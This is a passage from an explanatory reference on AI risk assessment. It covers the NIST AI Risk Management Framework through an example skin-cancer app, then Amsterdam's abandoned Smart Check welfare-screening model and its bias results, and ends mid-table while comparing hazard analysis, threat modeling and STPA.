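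**Explainability** concerns how the system reached its output, and **interpretability** concerns what the output means to the person using it. For the app, an explanation might be that the mole has an irregular border. With an interpretation, the nurse would know whether a score of 30 is a reason to refer someone.

**Privacy-enhanced.** Privacy covers freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, and people's control over information about themselves. It is broader than confidentiality, since an authorized person can also intrude.

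**Fair, with harmful bias managed.** Fairness includes concerns for equality and equity. NIST doesn't give a single standard, because ideas of fairness differ between cultures and applications. It also warns that reducing bias may not make a system fair. For example, the app could be equally accurate for everyone and still exclude people with tremors who can't hold a phone steady.

| Characteristic | How the mole app could fail without an attacker | Would a threat model examine it? |
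|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | It learned from a specialist's camera and misjudges phone photographs | Only errors that an attacker causes |
| Safe | It scores a photograph as harmless when the picture is too blurred to read | Only injuries that result from an attack |
| Secure and resilient | A power cut takes it offline, and the clinics have no fallback | Yes, but mainly for outages that someone causes on purpose |
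| Accountable and transparent | A patient never learns that software scored her mole, so she can't question the score | Only whether records show who did what |
| Explainable and interpretable | A nurse reads a score of 30 as a 30% chance of cancer, which it isn't | Rarely |
| Privacy-enhanced | The developer reuses patients' photographs for a cosmetics app without asking them | Leaks, but usually not uses by people with permission |
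| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It misses more cancers on dark skin because it learned mostly from light skin | Only bias that an attacker introduces |

Threat modelers can address nearly all of the characteristics, but they generally do so by considering how an attacker could undermine them. When no attacker is involved, only part of "secure and resilient" is clearly within the scope of threat modeling.

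According to NIST, trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, and a highly secure but unfair system is undesirable. The health service therefore shouldn't average its ratings across the seven characteristics, for much the same reason that Mantelero rates each right separately.

### Three kinds of bias

NIST divides bias in AI into three kinds, and all of them can occur without prejudice or any intention to discriminate.

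Computational and statistical bias often comes from a sample that doesn't represent the population, such as the app's shortage of photographs of dark skin. Developers can do a lot to address it, including collecting more of these photographs, giving the existing ones more weight in training, and testing the app separately for each group.

Systemic bias exists in organizations' practices and in society, and it can enter the data. The short stays of low-income patients in Microsoft's hospital example are one case, and the mole app's data could contain another. If people in a poor district rarely see a specialist, many of their cancers go undiagnosed, and the records list those moles as harmless. Adding more records from the district would reinforce the mistake. A specialist could re-examine the patients and correct the records, but even an app trained on perfect records wouldn't give patients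 access to a specialist if the district has none.

Human-cognitive bias concerns how people use a system's information to make a decision or fill in missing information. A nurse who trusts the app may accept a low score for a mole that has visibly changed. Developers have such biases too, such as assuming that every clinic has good lighting. The app could reduce the nurse's bias a little by hiding its score until the nurse has recorded an opinion, though a nurse with four minutes per patient might still defer to the score.

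NIST notes that AI can amplify people's biases when they make judgments based on perception, so that the decisions are more biased than those of the person or the AI alone. Assessing a mole by eye is one such judgment, so the health service would have to test nurses using the app, because testing only the software could miss the problem.

### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST groups the work into four functions, which break down into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result, such as having evaluated the system for fairness and bias, and the organization decides how to achieve it. NIST stresses that the framework isn't a checklist and that organizations can choose which subcategories to apply.

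| Function | Subcategories | Example for the mole app |
|---|---|---|
| Govern: set policies, roles and a culture of managing risk | 19 | The health service names an executive who is responsible for the app |
| Map: understand the context and the possible impacts | 18 | It lists the patients whose cancers the app could miss |
| Measure: test and track the risks | 22 | It tests the app on photographs from the clinics that will use it |
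| Manage: set priorities and respond | 13 | It decides whether to launch the app and who can switch it off |

Map 5 contains the subcategories on impacts. Under Map 5.1, an organization documents how likely and how large each impact is, good or bad. It can use evidence from similar systems, public incident reports and people outside the team, so it doesn't have to imagine every harm. Map 5.2 covers the staff and routines for regularly contacting people outside the team and using what they report. NIST provides no worksheet for either subcategory. The health service could use Microsoft's impact assessment template for Map 5.1, or borrow questions from Canada's.

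Under Govern 2, the organization documents who is responsible for mapping, measuring and managing risks and how they communicate (2.1), trains its staff and partners (2.2), and has its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk (2.3). Govern 3.2 adds separate roles for human oversight, which in this case would include the nurse's. NIST doesn't assign these roles to particular departments, and organizations divide them differently. It does recommend separating the people who build and use a model from those who check it.

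Only one of the 72 subcategories, Measure 2.7, mentions security. Under it, the organization evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. Other parts of Measure 2 cover the remaining characteristics about as briefly, mostly in one sentence each.

Measure 1.1 has organizations document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. For the mole app, one such risk is missed cancer. A patient with a low score usually doesn't see a specialist, so nobody finds out whether the score was wrong. The app could appear highly accurate for months even if it were missing cancers. The health service could refer a random sample of low-scoring patients to specialists, and if it can't afford to, it should at least document that it doesn't know how many cancers the app misses.

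Under Manage 2.1, the organization also considers alternatives that don't involve AI, such as training nurses to recognize suspicious moles, whereas a threat model normally assumes that someone will build the system.

### When privacy protection costs accuracy

The characteristics can conflict. NIST warns that when data is sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which can then affect fairness.

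The health service wants to know how common skin cancer is in each group of patients, so that nurses can refer people from high-risk groups at a lower score. Exact counts could reveal a patient's diagnosis, because someone who knew the diagnoses of everyone else in a small group could work out the last one from the total. The health service therefore uses differential privacy, which adds a random number to each count before anyone sees it.

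A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, this factor is about 1.1, so the result reveals very little about any one patient.

The standard method for counts draws the random number from a Laplace distribution, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is 1/ε. Dividing this by the number of patients in the group, n, gives the average error in the group's cancer rate:

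average error = 1 / (ε × n)

| Group | Patients | Cancers | True rate | Average error, ε = 0.1 | Average error, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 0.1 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |
| Small | 200 | 10 | 5% | 5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |

Both groups have the same true rate and get the same protection. With the stronger setting, the random number has an average size of 10. That hardly matters for a count of 500, but it is as large as the small group's entire count. The small group's published count has an 18% chance of being zero or less. The health service might then conclude that these patients rarely get skin cancer and make it harder for them to see a specialist.

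Raising ε to 1 makes the error ten times smaller, but it also raises the factor to about 2.7, which weakens everyone's protection. Members of the small group may need that protection most, because they are often the easiest to identify. Merging them with a larger group would also reduce the error, but it would hide any real difference between the two groups. Data from more patients would help, if there are more. NIST leaves the choice to organizations. It says the answer depends on the values at stake, and that organizations should resolve such conflicts openly and be able to justify the result.

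A security team would probably consider the random numbers a success, since they make it harder to find out whether a particular person is in the data. The threat model wouldn't include the small group's loss. Someone has to check how a defense affects the other six characteristics, and the threat modelers can't do this alone unless they have the group sizes and know what the counts are for.

### The framework in late 2026

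NIST is revising the framework, partly on orders from the White House. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the government's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In June 2026, the agency's main page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, still described the revision as under way, so organizations are working from the 2023 text.

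That text doesn't contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change", although Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact. The instruction on diversity affects more of the text. All of Govern 3 is under the heading of workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and in its first subcategory a diverse team informs decisions about risk. NIST could delete this without changing the fairness characteristic. But a less diverse team may know less about the people affected, so the deletion could make unfairness harder to find.

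The instruction may have a larger effect on the generative AI profile, a companion document from July 2024 that applies the four functions to systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile covers twelve risks, including information security and information integrity, which includes misinformation. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

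Newer NIST documents refer to AI as "super intelligence" or "SI". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to make this change in most official documents. For now, the new term covers the same systems. NIST updated its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order, but the page still lists the framework under its original name.

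### A separate profile for security

NIST is developing its detailed advice on AI and cybersecurity in another document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The preliminary draft, published in December 2025, is organized around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which companies already use for other software. It covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend against attacks, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first of these resembles a threat model of the mole app. NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft in 2026.

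Megas and colleagues describe the AI framework as broadly covering responsible use and referring readers elsewhere for tools to manage cybersecurity risks. Microsoft's 2022 Standard and Canada's questionnaire take the same approach. This suits the people involved, because a security engineer can keep using a familiar framework, and someone testing the app on different skin colors doesn't need advice on network defenses.

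The disadvantage of separate documents is that each group can finish its own without reading the other. According to the consultancy KPMG (2026), NIST expects organizations to use the two together. In 2023, NIST also argued that treating AI risks along with cybersecurity and privacy risks would produce a more integrated result. When the documents are separate, that integration depends on people passing on what they find. In the differential privacy example, the security team would have to tell the fairness reviewers that it had added random numbers to the counts.

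NIST's latest work on attacks is also separate from the framework. In November 2026, the agency released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and their mitigations, with a focus on AI agents. The taxonomy is meant to give people who manage the security of these systems a common language (NIST, 2026).

Incident response is an exception. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants. The report covers both cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Combining them is sensible because the cause often isn't clear at first. If the mole app suddenly starts giving everyone low scores, the health service needs to stop using them, whether someone has tampered with the app or the clinics have bought new phones.

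### The international standards

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives more guidance on impact assessment than Map 5 does. It covers when to assess an AI system, who should be responsible, what to document and who should approve the result. The assessment considers effects on individuals, groups and societies, including the effects of foreseeable misuse. Under the standard, organizations set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, as Microsoft does.

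ISO/IEC 42005 contains recommendations, so organizations can't get a certificate for following it. They can get one for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard that covers managing AI across an organization and requires impact assessments. A certificate shows that the health service has a process for assessing the app, but not that the app finds cancers equally well on dark and light skin.

### Whom the frameworks suit

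An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that AI risk management is on course to produce practices that "fit the workflows and expertise of powerful entities" and don't reduce harm enough. It criticizes several frameworks, including NIST's and the EU's AI Act, for mostly letting the organizations that build and use AI decide which risks matter and what to do about them. Each organization then works on its own part of the system, usually with technical tools, although the harm may come from how the parts interact.

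The essay compares this to Hurricane Katrina. After a levee failed, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defenses, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. The mole app could have the same problem on a smaller scale if the developer improves the model and the health service trains its nurses, but patients in the poor district still can't get an appointment.

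The essay also draws on earlier research into corporate regulation, which found that company routines can filter out the information about risk that regulators want companies to find. This seems plausible for harms that cost the company nothing and victims rarely report, such as a missed cancer.

Other scholars, including Coglianese and Crum, reply that putting companies in charge is the only realistic option, because governments don't have comparable expertise or resources. The essay agrees that companies' expertise is necessary but argues that it isn't sufficient. It recommends that policymakers give companies incentives to involve outside experts in deciding where and how to reduce risks, and it calls for public and private investment in the research and infrastructure this would take.

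The reply is persuasive about testing, since the developer knows the model best and has the most access to it. It is less persuasive about what to test for. A patients' group can point out that a district has no specialist without knowing anything about machine learning, and the developer's engineers probably wouldn't think of that.

NIST's framework does include outsiders. Govern 5.1 covers collecting feedback from people outside the team, and Measure 3.3 covers ways for affected communities to report problems and appeal. But under Measure 1.3, organizations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company comfortable with a risk can therefore decide it doesn't need to consult the people who bear it, which supports the essay's criticism.

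NIST acknowledged in 2023 that using the framework wouldn't by itself create the right incentives, and that organizations could game or oversimplify their measurements. It also postponed evaluating the framework's effectiveness. A good evaluation would compare organizations that use the framework with similar ones that don't, and count the people harmed as well as the documents completed.

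## Amsterdam's trial of a model to screen welfare applications

Amsterdam is a rare case where outsiders can compare an organization's assessment of a system with what the system then did to people. From 2019 to 2023, the city developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city took most of the precautions that assessment frameworks recommend, tried the model on real applicants, and then abandoned it.

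MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project together. The city gave them several versions of the model and ran their tests on personal data that it couldn't legally share. The Pulitzer Center republished the magazine's article, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports published the calculations in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

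### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city policy adviser.

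Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first decision. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", meaning likely to contain a major error, whether or not the applicant intended fraud. The city's analysts trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The final list excluded gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

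The model scored each fact and added up the scores, so an official could see which facts had raised the total. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, note that this is only a partial explanation, because how the model scores a single fact is still a black box.

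The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

### Approval and objections

Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in a public list of government algorithms, mentions a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment and a security check. It also describes three steps that employees took after the model flagged an application. One employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

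City staff first presented the plan in the fall of 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 people, including welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, the council called for the project to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms. It also considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

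The 3% figure strengthens this last objection. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, or 70 in every 1,000. If 30 of those 1,000 had committed fraud, at least 40 of the 70 investigations would find no fraud, however well the caseworkers chose. The city was also looking for honest mistakes, and a good model might require fewer investigations, but it would still have to process the data of all 1,000 applicants.

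The city dropped age and some other variables from the model and continued with the project. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's input as valuable, but Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, remembers that "everyone was against it."

### Bias in the first model

In May 2022 the analysts tried the first model on recent applications. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and men 14% more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city counted Africa, Latin America, Turkey and most of Asia as non-Western in an earlier test of another model, described in Openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*.

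The analysts also tested the caseworkers, which few organizations do before they automate a decision. Unlike the model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

"More often" can mean several things here, depending on which people the analyst divides by. Amsterdam chose the false positive share:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group

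Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the first model.

| Measure | What it compares between groups | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants whom the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flags | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
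| False discovery rate | Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city rejected the last measure because it considered it a measure of how efficient the predictions were. The measure it chose was meant to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

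That is a reasonable aim, but the false positive share is a flawed measure of it because it divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones needed no investigation. If the city had met its target exactly by lowering the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, matching the Dutch share, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in the application would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one.

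The same correction would also have widened the gap in the last row. If the model kept all its correct flags, 28% of the flags against non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. Conflicts like this are unavoidable when the groups differ in the share of their applications that need investigating.

### Reweighting the past cases

The analysts corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of people with a Western one. They did the opposite for cases that hadn't deserved investigation.

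Suppose investigators had found problems in 60% of the non-Western cases and 45% of the Western ones (invented figures). The analysts could weight the cases so that the rate was 50% in both groups. Nationality wasn't one of the 15 inputs, but inputs such as the number of addresses may differ between the groups. The new weights weaken the link between those inputs and a high score.

Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share on the data the city had, and the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took these results as grounds to proceed: "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

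However, the analysts had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the gap grew after the reweighting. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials in a letter that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that this would be hard to detect.

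### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Openresearch.amsterdam dates the pilot from April to August, while Lighthouse Reports says it started in June.

| | Caseworkers, before the pilot | First model | Reweighted model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality: who got more wrong flags | Dutch | Non-Dutch | About equal | Dutch |
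| Sex: who got more wrong flags | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Parenthood: who got more wrong flags | Not checked | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

The city hadn't looked at parenthood in its bias analysis, so that row comes from the journalists.

They also found that the model flagged more people than the old process, although it was supposed to flag fewer, and was no better at finding applications that should be flagged. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, however, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

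The two accounts of performance can't both be right, and the design of the pilot makes it hard to tell which one is. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there was nothing to compare it with during those months. According to the Pulitzer Center article, however, a human reviewed each application at the same time. The journalists' figures are also limited because they rely on totals that the city supplied, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results when it reran parts of its analysis.

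Calling the pilot's results on bias "inconclusive" may be fair, at least for the gap between women and men. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women (invented counts with roughly the same 22% gap). If the model treated both sexes alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A longer pilot would have given a clearer answer, but it would have put more people through wrongful investigations.

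De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why the balance didn't last

Whether a model's error shares are equal depends on who applies. Suppose, for example, that a model wrongly flags 20% of people who have had benefits before and 10% of people who haven't, whatever their nationality.

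| | Dutch with earlier benefits | Non-Dutch with earlier benefits | Dutch wrongly flagged | Non-Dutch wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 50% | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| New applicants | 70% | 40% | 17% | 14% |

The model is the same in both rows. It would pass a bias test on the past cases but still treat the new applicants unequally.

Smart Check's past cases also differed from its new applicants in a more basic way. The model learned from people the city had already chosen to investigate, more than half of whom were labeled "investigation-worthy". Caseworkers screening ordinary applications flagged only about 7%. Because of this difference, a cutoff of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain why the model flagged too many of them. The city also admitted that the labels were partly a matter of opinion.

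Raising the cutoff would have easily reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports considers the reversal of the bias harder to explain, and nobody has established its cause. The reweighting may have fit the old cases too closely, the applicants may have changed, or chance may have played a part.

### What STRIDE would have reported

A STRIDE analysis of Smart Check would have listed threats much like those to Microsoft's hospital system, such as an employee lowering a friend's score, a thief copying applicants' citizen service numbers, or an outage delaying payments to people with no savings. The security check listed in the register, the BIO Quickscan, may well have covered some of these threats, since it is part of the Dutch government's information security baseline.

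Security threat modeling would have left out the women, parents and Dutch nationals whom the model wrongly flagged, like the low-income patients in the hospital example. It also wouldn't have treated the city's own reweighting of the training data as a threat, although the same change by a saboteur would have counted as tampering.

As one of its safeguards, the city published the kinds of data the model used and gave journalists working versions of it. This is how the bias against parents came to light. But a security analyst might have objected to the openness, because an applicant who knew how assets affected the score could misreport them.

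### Whether the assessment worked

On one reading, Amsterdam's caution worked. The city set conditions, tested the model on a limited number of people for a few months, and stopped when it found that it couldn't rule out discrimination. By contrast, when the Dutch national government earlier used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years.

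The live test deserves the credit, though, because the model had passed all the written assessments and outside reviews. Stopping the model also sent applicants back to caseworkers whose known errors fell on women and Dutch nationals, as the model's did in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this "a bit like no decision". If bias was the reason to stop the model, the caseworkers' process deserved the same scrutiny.

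Critics of the project think the city tested for bias too early, before it had settled whether it should score welfare applicants at all. Two months before the test that found bias against migrants, the Participation Council told the city to stop, and most of its objections would have applied even to a perfectly balanced model. Narayanan (2025) makes the general case in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, using the example of an American tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend. The tool's critics concentrated on its higher error rate for Black defendants, but equal error rates would not have settled whether a court may detain people for crimes they haven't committed.

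Meuwese and colleagues find the same omission in Amsterdam's documents, which explain why the city picked this type of model and these variables, but not why it needed machine learning or whether simple rules would be enough. The human rights assessment did not require the city to answer these questions. It sets out how to map the effects on people's rights but, like the EU's rights assessment, leaves the final weighing to the organization.

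Whether a city should profile its poorest residents is arguably a political choice that no form can settle. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, makes a similar point: "that's something you cannot put into a checkbox." But she learned of Smart Check only in the month when the pilot was due to start, after the city had worked on it for years. The Participation Council had considered the system's purpose early enough, but it could only advise.

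This seems to be where the process failed. An assessment can't settle a political question, but it can put the question to elected politicians before anyone builds the system and require them to answer. Meuwese and colleagues also suggest that independent committees publish reasoned judgments on particular cases for other cities to draw on. The foundation Algorithm Audit, with which all three are affiliated, has done this for a similar system in Rotterdam. Its committee accepted algorithmic profiling under strict conditions but rejected the type of model Rotterdam had used. In November 2023, De Zwart advised Amsterdam to end Smart Check altogether because the city hadn't shown that it was necessary or useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

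### Since the pilot

The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft letter from 2024, tells the city council that a second person checks every decision on an application and that staff can take a course on working without prejudice. It doesn't include the Smart Check findings, only a note to consider adding them. The draft also reports that only four complaints about the welfare department since 2020 had "discrimination" in their subject. As with the hiring filter, a lack of complaints is little evidence of how often discrimination happens.

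In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) attributes this to an evaluation that found the system wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), welfare clients or their representatives must hold at least six of up to twelve seats on a successor.

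Dutch experts have been drawing up a technical agreement on how to test profiling algorithms for discrimination, but Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) finds that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far the statistical measures match the legal test. Better procedures may also fail to gain the trust of the people affected. In research described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

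Smart Check's register entry, last updated in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. The entry still contains the claims made before the pilot, including that the model can judge better than a member of staff which applications to investigate.

De Zwart had asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Amsterdam hasn't built one, but since July 2025 it has used a tool that identifies qualifying requests for municipal tax relief. An employee still makes the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*.

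## Whether harm analysis and threat modeling should be one process

Amsterdam put Smart Check through a security check and three impact assessments. Combining this work could save effort and catch problems that separate forms miss, but people who want to combine it disagree about which analysis should include the other. Khlaaf would make threat modeling one part of a wider hazard analysis, while Microsoft has started adding harms to its threat models. Other researchers have borrowed a method from aviation safety or written new threat models for harms such as domestic abuse.

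### Threats as one kind of hazard

Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system, from safety, which protects its surroundings. She argues that a system can hurt people while doing what its makers intended, like the driverless car that took the correct lane. She therefore objects when AI developers equate safety with "value alignment", making a system's goals and behavior match human values. She sees alignment as just another requirement, and a system that meets a well-meant requirement can still do harm.

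Her third premise is that a threat is a kind of hazard. A hazard analysis can therefore cover threats, but a threat model cannot cover most other hazards, such as unrepresentative training data. She concludes that when harm is the main concern, threat modeling should be part of a larger safety assessment and feed its findings into it.

Some attacks hurt only a company, such as when a competitor copies a bank's credit model. Khlaaf can still include them because her definition of safety covers assets as well as people. But her top severity rating, "catastrophic", covers both deaths and "significant system or asset loss", so a hospital using her scale could give a stolen model the same rating as a patient's death.

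She also opposes ranking harms with security scores such as DREAD or the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Both rate individual software vulnerabilities, not the design of a whole system, and she cites research that finds such scores subjective. DREAD can also underrate harms that are hard to notice, because besides damage and affected users, it rates how easily someone could reproduce, exploit and discover a flaw. In the hospital bed system from Microsoft's guide, nobody exploits the error about low-income patients, and the error is hard to discover. It would score low on both counts, even though going unnoticed makes the harm worse because nobody fixes it.

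### Operational design domains

Before listing hazards, an assessor needs to know where people will use the system. Khlaaf borrows the operational design domain from automated driving to describe the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general, so she thinks it unproductive to start by assessing a general-purpose AI model for every conceivable task.

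Her version for AI has five parts: the application, the people involved, how harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or religion, and assets. The assessor chooses an application, works through the other four parts and their combinations, and records each hazard. One of her entries is about software that looks for skin cancer in photographs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The training data doesn't properly represent some groups |
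| Trigger | Someone uses the software on non-white skin |
| Application | Human health |
| People involved | End user |
| Route | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Asset | Data |
| Possible effect | The software is more likely to miss a cancer |
| Risk | 2B |

A risk rating of 2B means that a hazard is "critical", the second of four severity levels, and "probable", the second of five likelihood levels. Khlaaf's biased language model, which she rates critical and occasional, would get a 2C. The team then plans mitigations, rates each hazard again, and repeats this until no undesirable risk remains.

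This would have helped with the hospital bed system. Khlaaf's 19 protected characteristics include class and property, so an assessor would have had to think about poorer patients, whom the examples in Canada's questionnaire leave out. But the list takes a long time to work through, because 19 characteristics and seven kinds of asset make 133 pairs to consider for a single application, before the assessor gets to people and routes. A real team would skip most of the pairs, probably including some that mattered.

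The likelihood rating, the B in 2B, is the more serious problem. Khlaaf concedes that estimating the likelihood of AI failures is still an open problem, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. The rating is therefore a judgment, much like the DREAD scores she rejects. A developer could replace this judgment with a measurement by testing the software on enough photographs of dark skin. It's harder to see how anyone would measure the likelihood that a chatbot will radicalize someone, a harm she also counts as critical.

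### Harms inside the threat model

In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft avoids this problem by leaving likelihood out of the ranking. It also merges the two kinds of analysis in the opposite direction from Khlaaf, by asking threat modelers to treat bias, overreliance, loss of trust and persuasive but wrong answers as "first-class concerns" alongside security failures. Microsoft advises them to decide early what the system must never do, and to rethink any feature they can't defend without unacceptable harm to stakeholders.

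Galinkin (2022) had made a similar proposal in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*. He argued that fairness metrics and explanations of a model's output aren't enough, and that AI developers should borrow design reviews, threat modeling and incident response from security. His version of threat modeling covers how users could harm each other and how the system itself could harm them. One of his examples is a biased algorithm for setting bail, which can do harm without a malicious user.

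Microsoft argues for ranking by impact alone because even a one-in-a-million failure will happen many times a day in a large enough service. But calculating how many times requires multiplying the failure's likelihood per use by the number of uses. Scale is therefore a reason not to dismiss a failure for its low likelihood per use, but it doesn't justify ignoring how often the failure happens. In the invented figures below, a chatbot that handles a billion messages a day fails in two ways, and the last column shows how many days its users lose to each failure.

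| Failure | Likelihood per message | Failures per day | Days lost per failure | Total days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice about a drug puts a user in the hospital | 1 in a billion | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A wrong deadline makes a user redo an application | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |

The drug advice ranks first by impact, but the deadline ranks first after multiplication. The size of the service doesn't change this order because it multiplies both rows equally. Many people would still fix the drug advice first, since a hospital stay is worse than the same number of days spent on paperwork, but that is a reason to measure impact better.

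Uncertainty about likelihood is a better reason to rank by impact. If the drug failure were 100 times as likely as the team thought, its expected loss would be 1,000 days and it would move to the top. A team that wants to launch a product also has a reason to guess low, and Microsoft warns that a low likelihood can create "false comfort". It makes sense to multiply likelihood by impact when the likelihoods come from measurements, and to rank by impact alone when they are guesses. Even then, a team with twenty severe harms needs some way to choose among them.

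Adding harms to a threat model also doesn't change who does the modeling. In *Who Are "We"?*, Shostack regrets implying that threat modeling techniques are universal. Microsoft developed its methods for technical staff building a system, and he recalls that they didn't often discuss the concerns of the people it would affect.

Shostack's main example is a smart lock that other researchers analyzed for the risk of partner violence. Designers normally assume that a system's administrator is trustworthy. But if Alice manages the lock, her abusive partner Bob may know her password or demand access. The lock may also notify him when she tries to restrict him, so a setting meant to protect her could get her hurt. Shostack expects that designers who notice how complicated this is may call it an "edge case" and give it a low priority.

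Microsoft's guidance doesn't remove this risk. It describes threat modeling as a shared responsibility across engineering, product and design, but people in all three groups usually work for the company. It recommends starting by mapping where untrusted data enters the system, deciding what the system must never do, and planning how to detect and respond to failures. None of these steps involves listing the people affected. The team behind the hospital bed system could map every source of untrusted data and still miss the low-income patients, because the misleading records are the hospital's own.

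Shostack suggests simpler questions for people who didn't build a system: what they have received, how it could hurt them, whether they can protect themselves, and whether they should use it at all. These questions would help someone shopping for a lock more than they would help the applicants in the hiring filter example, who can't choose whether an employer screens them.

### System-theoretic process analysis

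System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, doesn't require estimates of likelihood. It grew out of work by Nancy Leveson, who proposed in the early 2000s that accidents come from interactions among machines, people and organizations as well as from broken parts. Engineers have used STPA in aviation, nuclear power and NASA's space program.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains the four steps. The table applies them to the hospital bed system, using this reference's own examples.

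| Step | What the analyst does | Hospital bed system |
|---|---|---|
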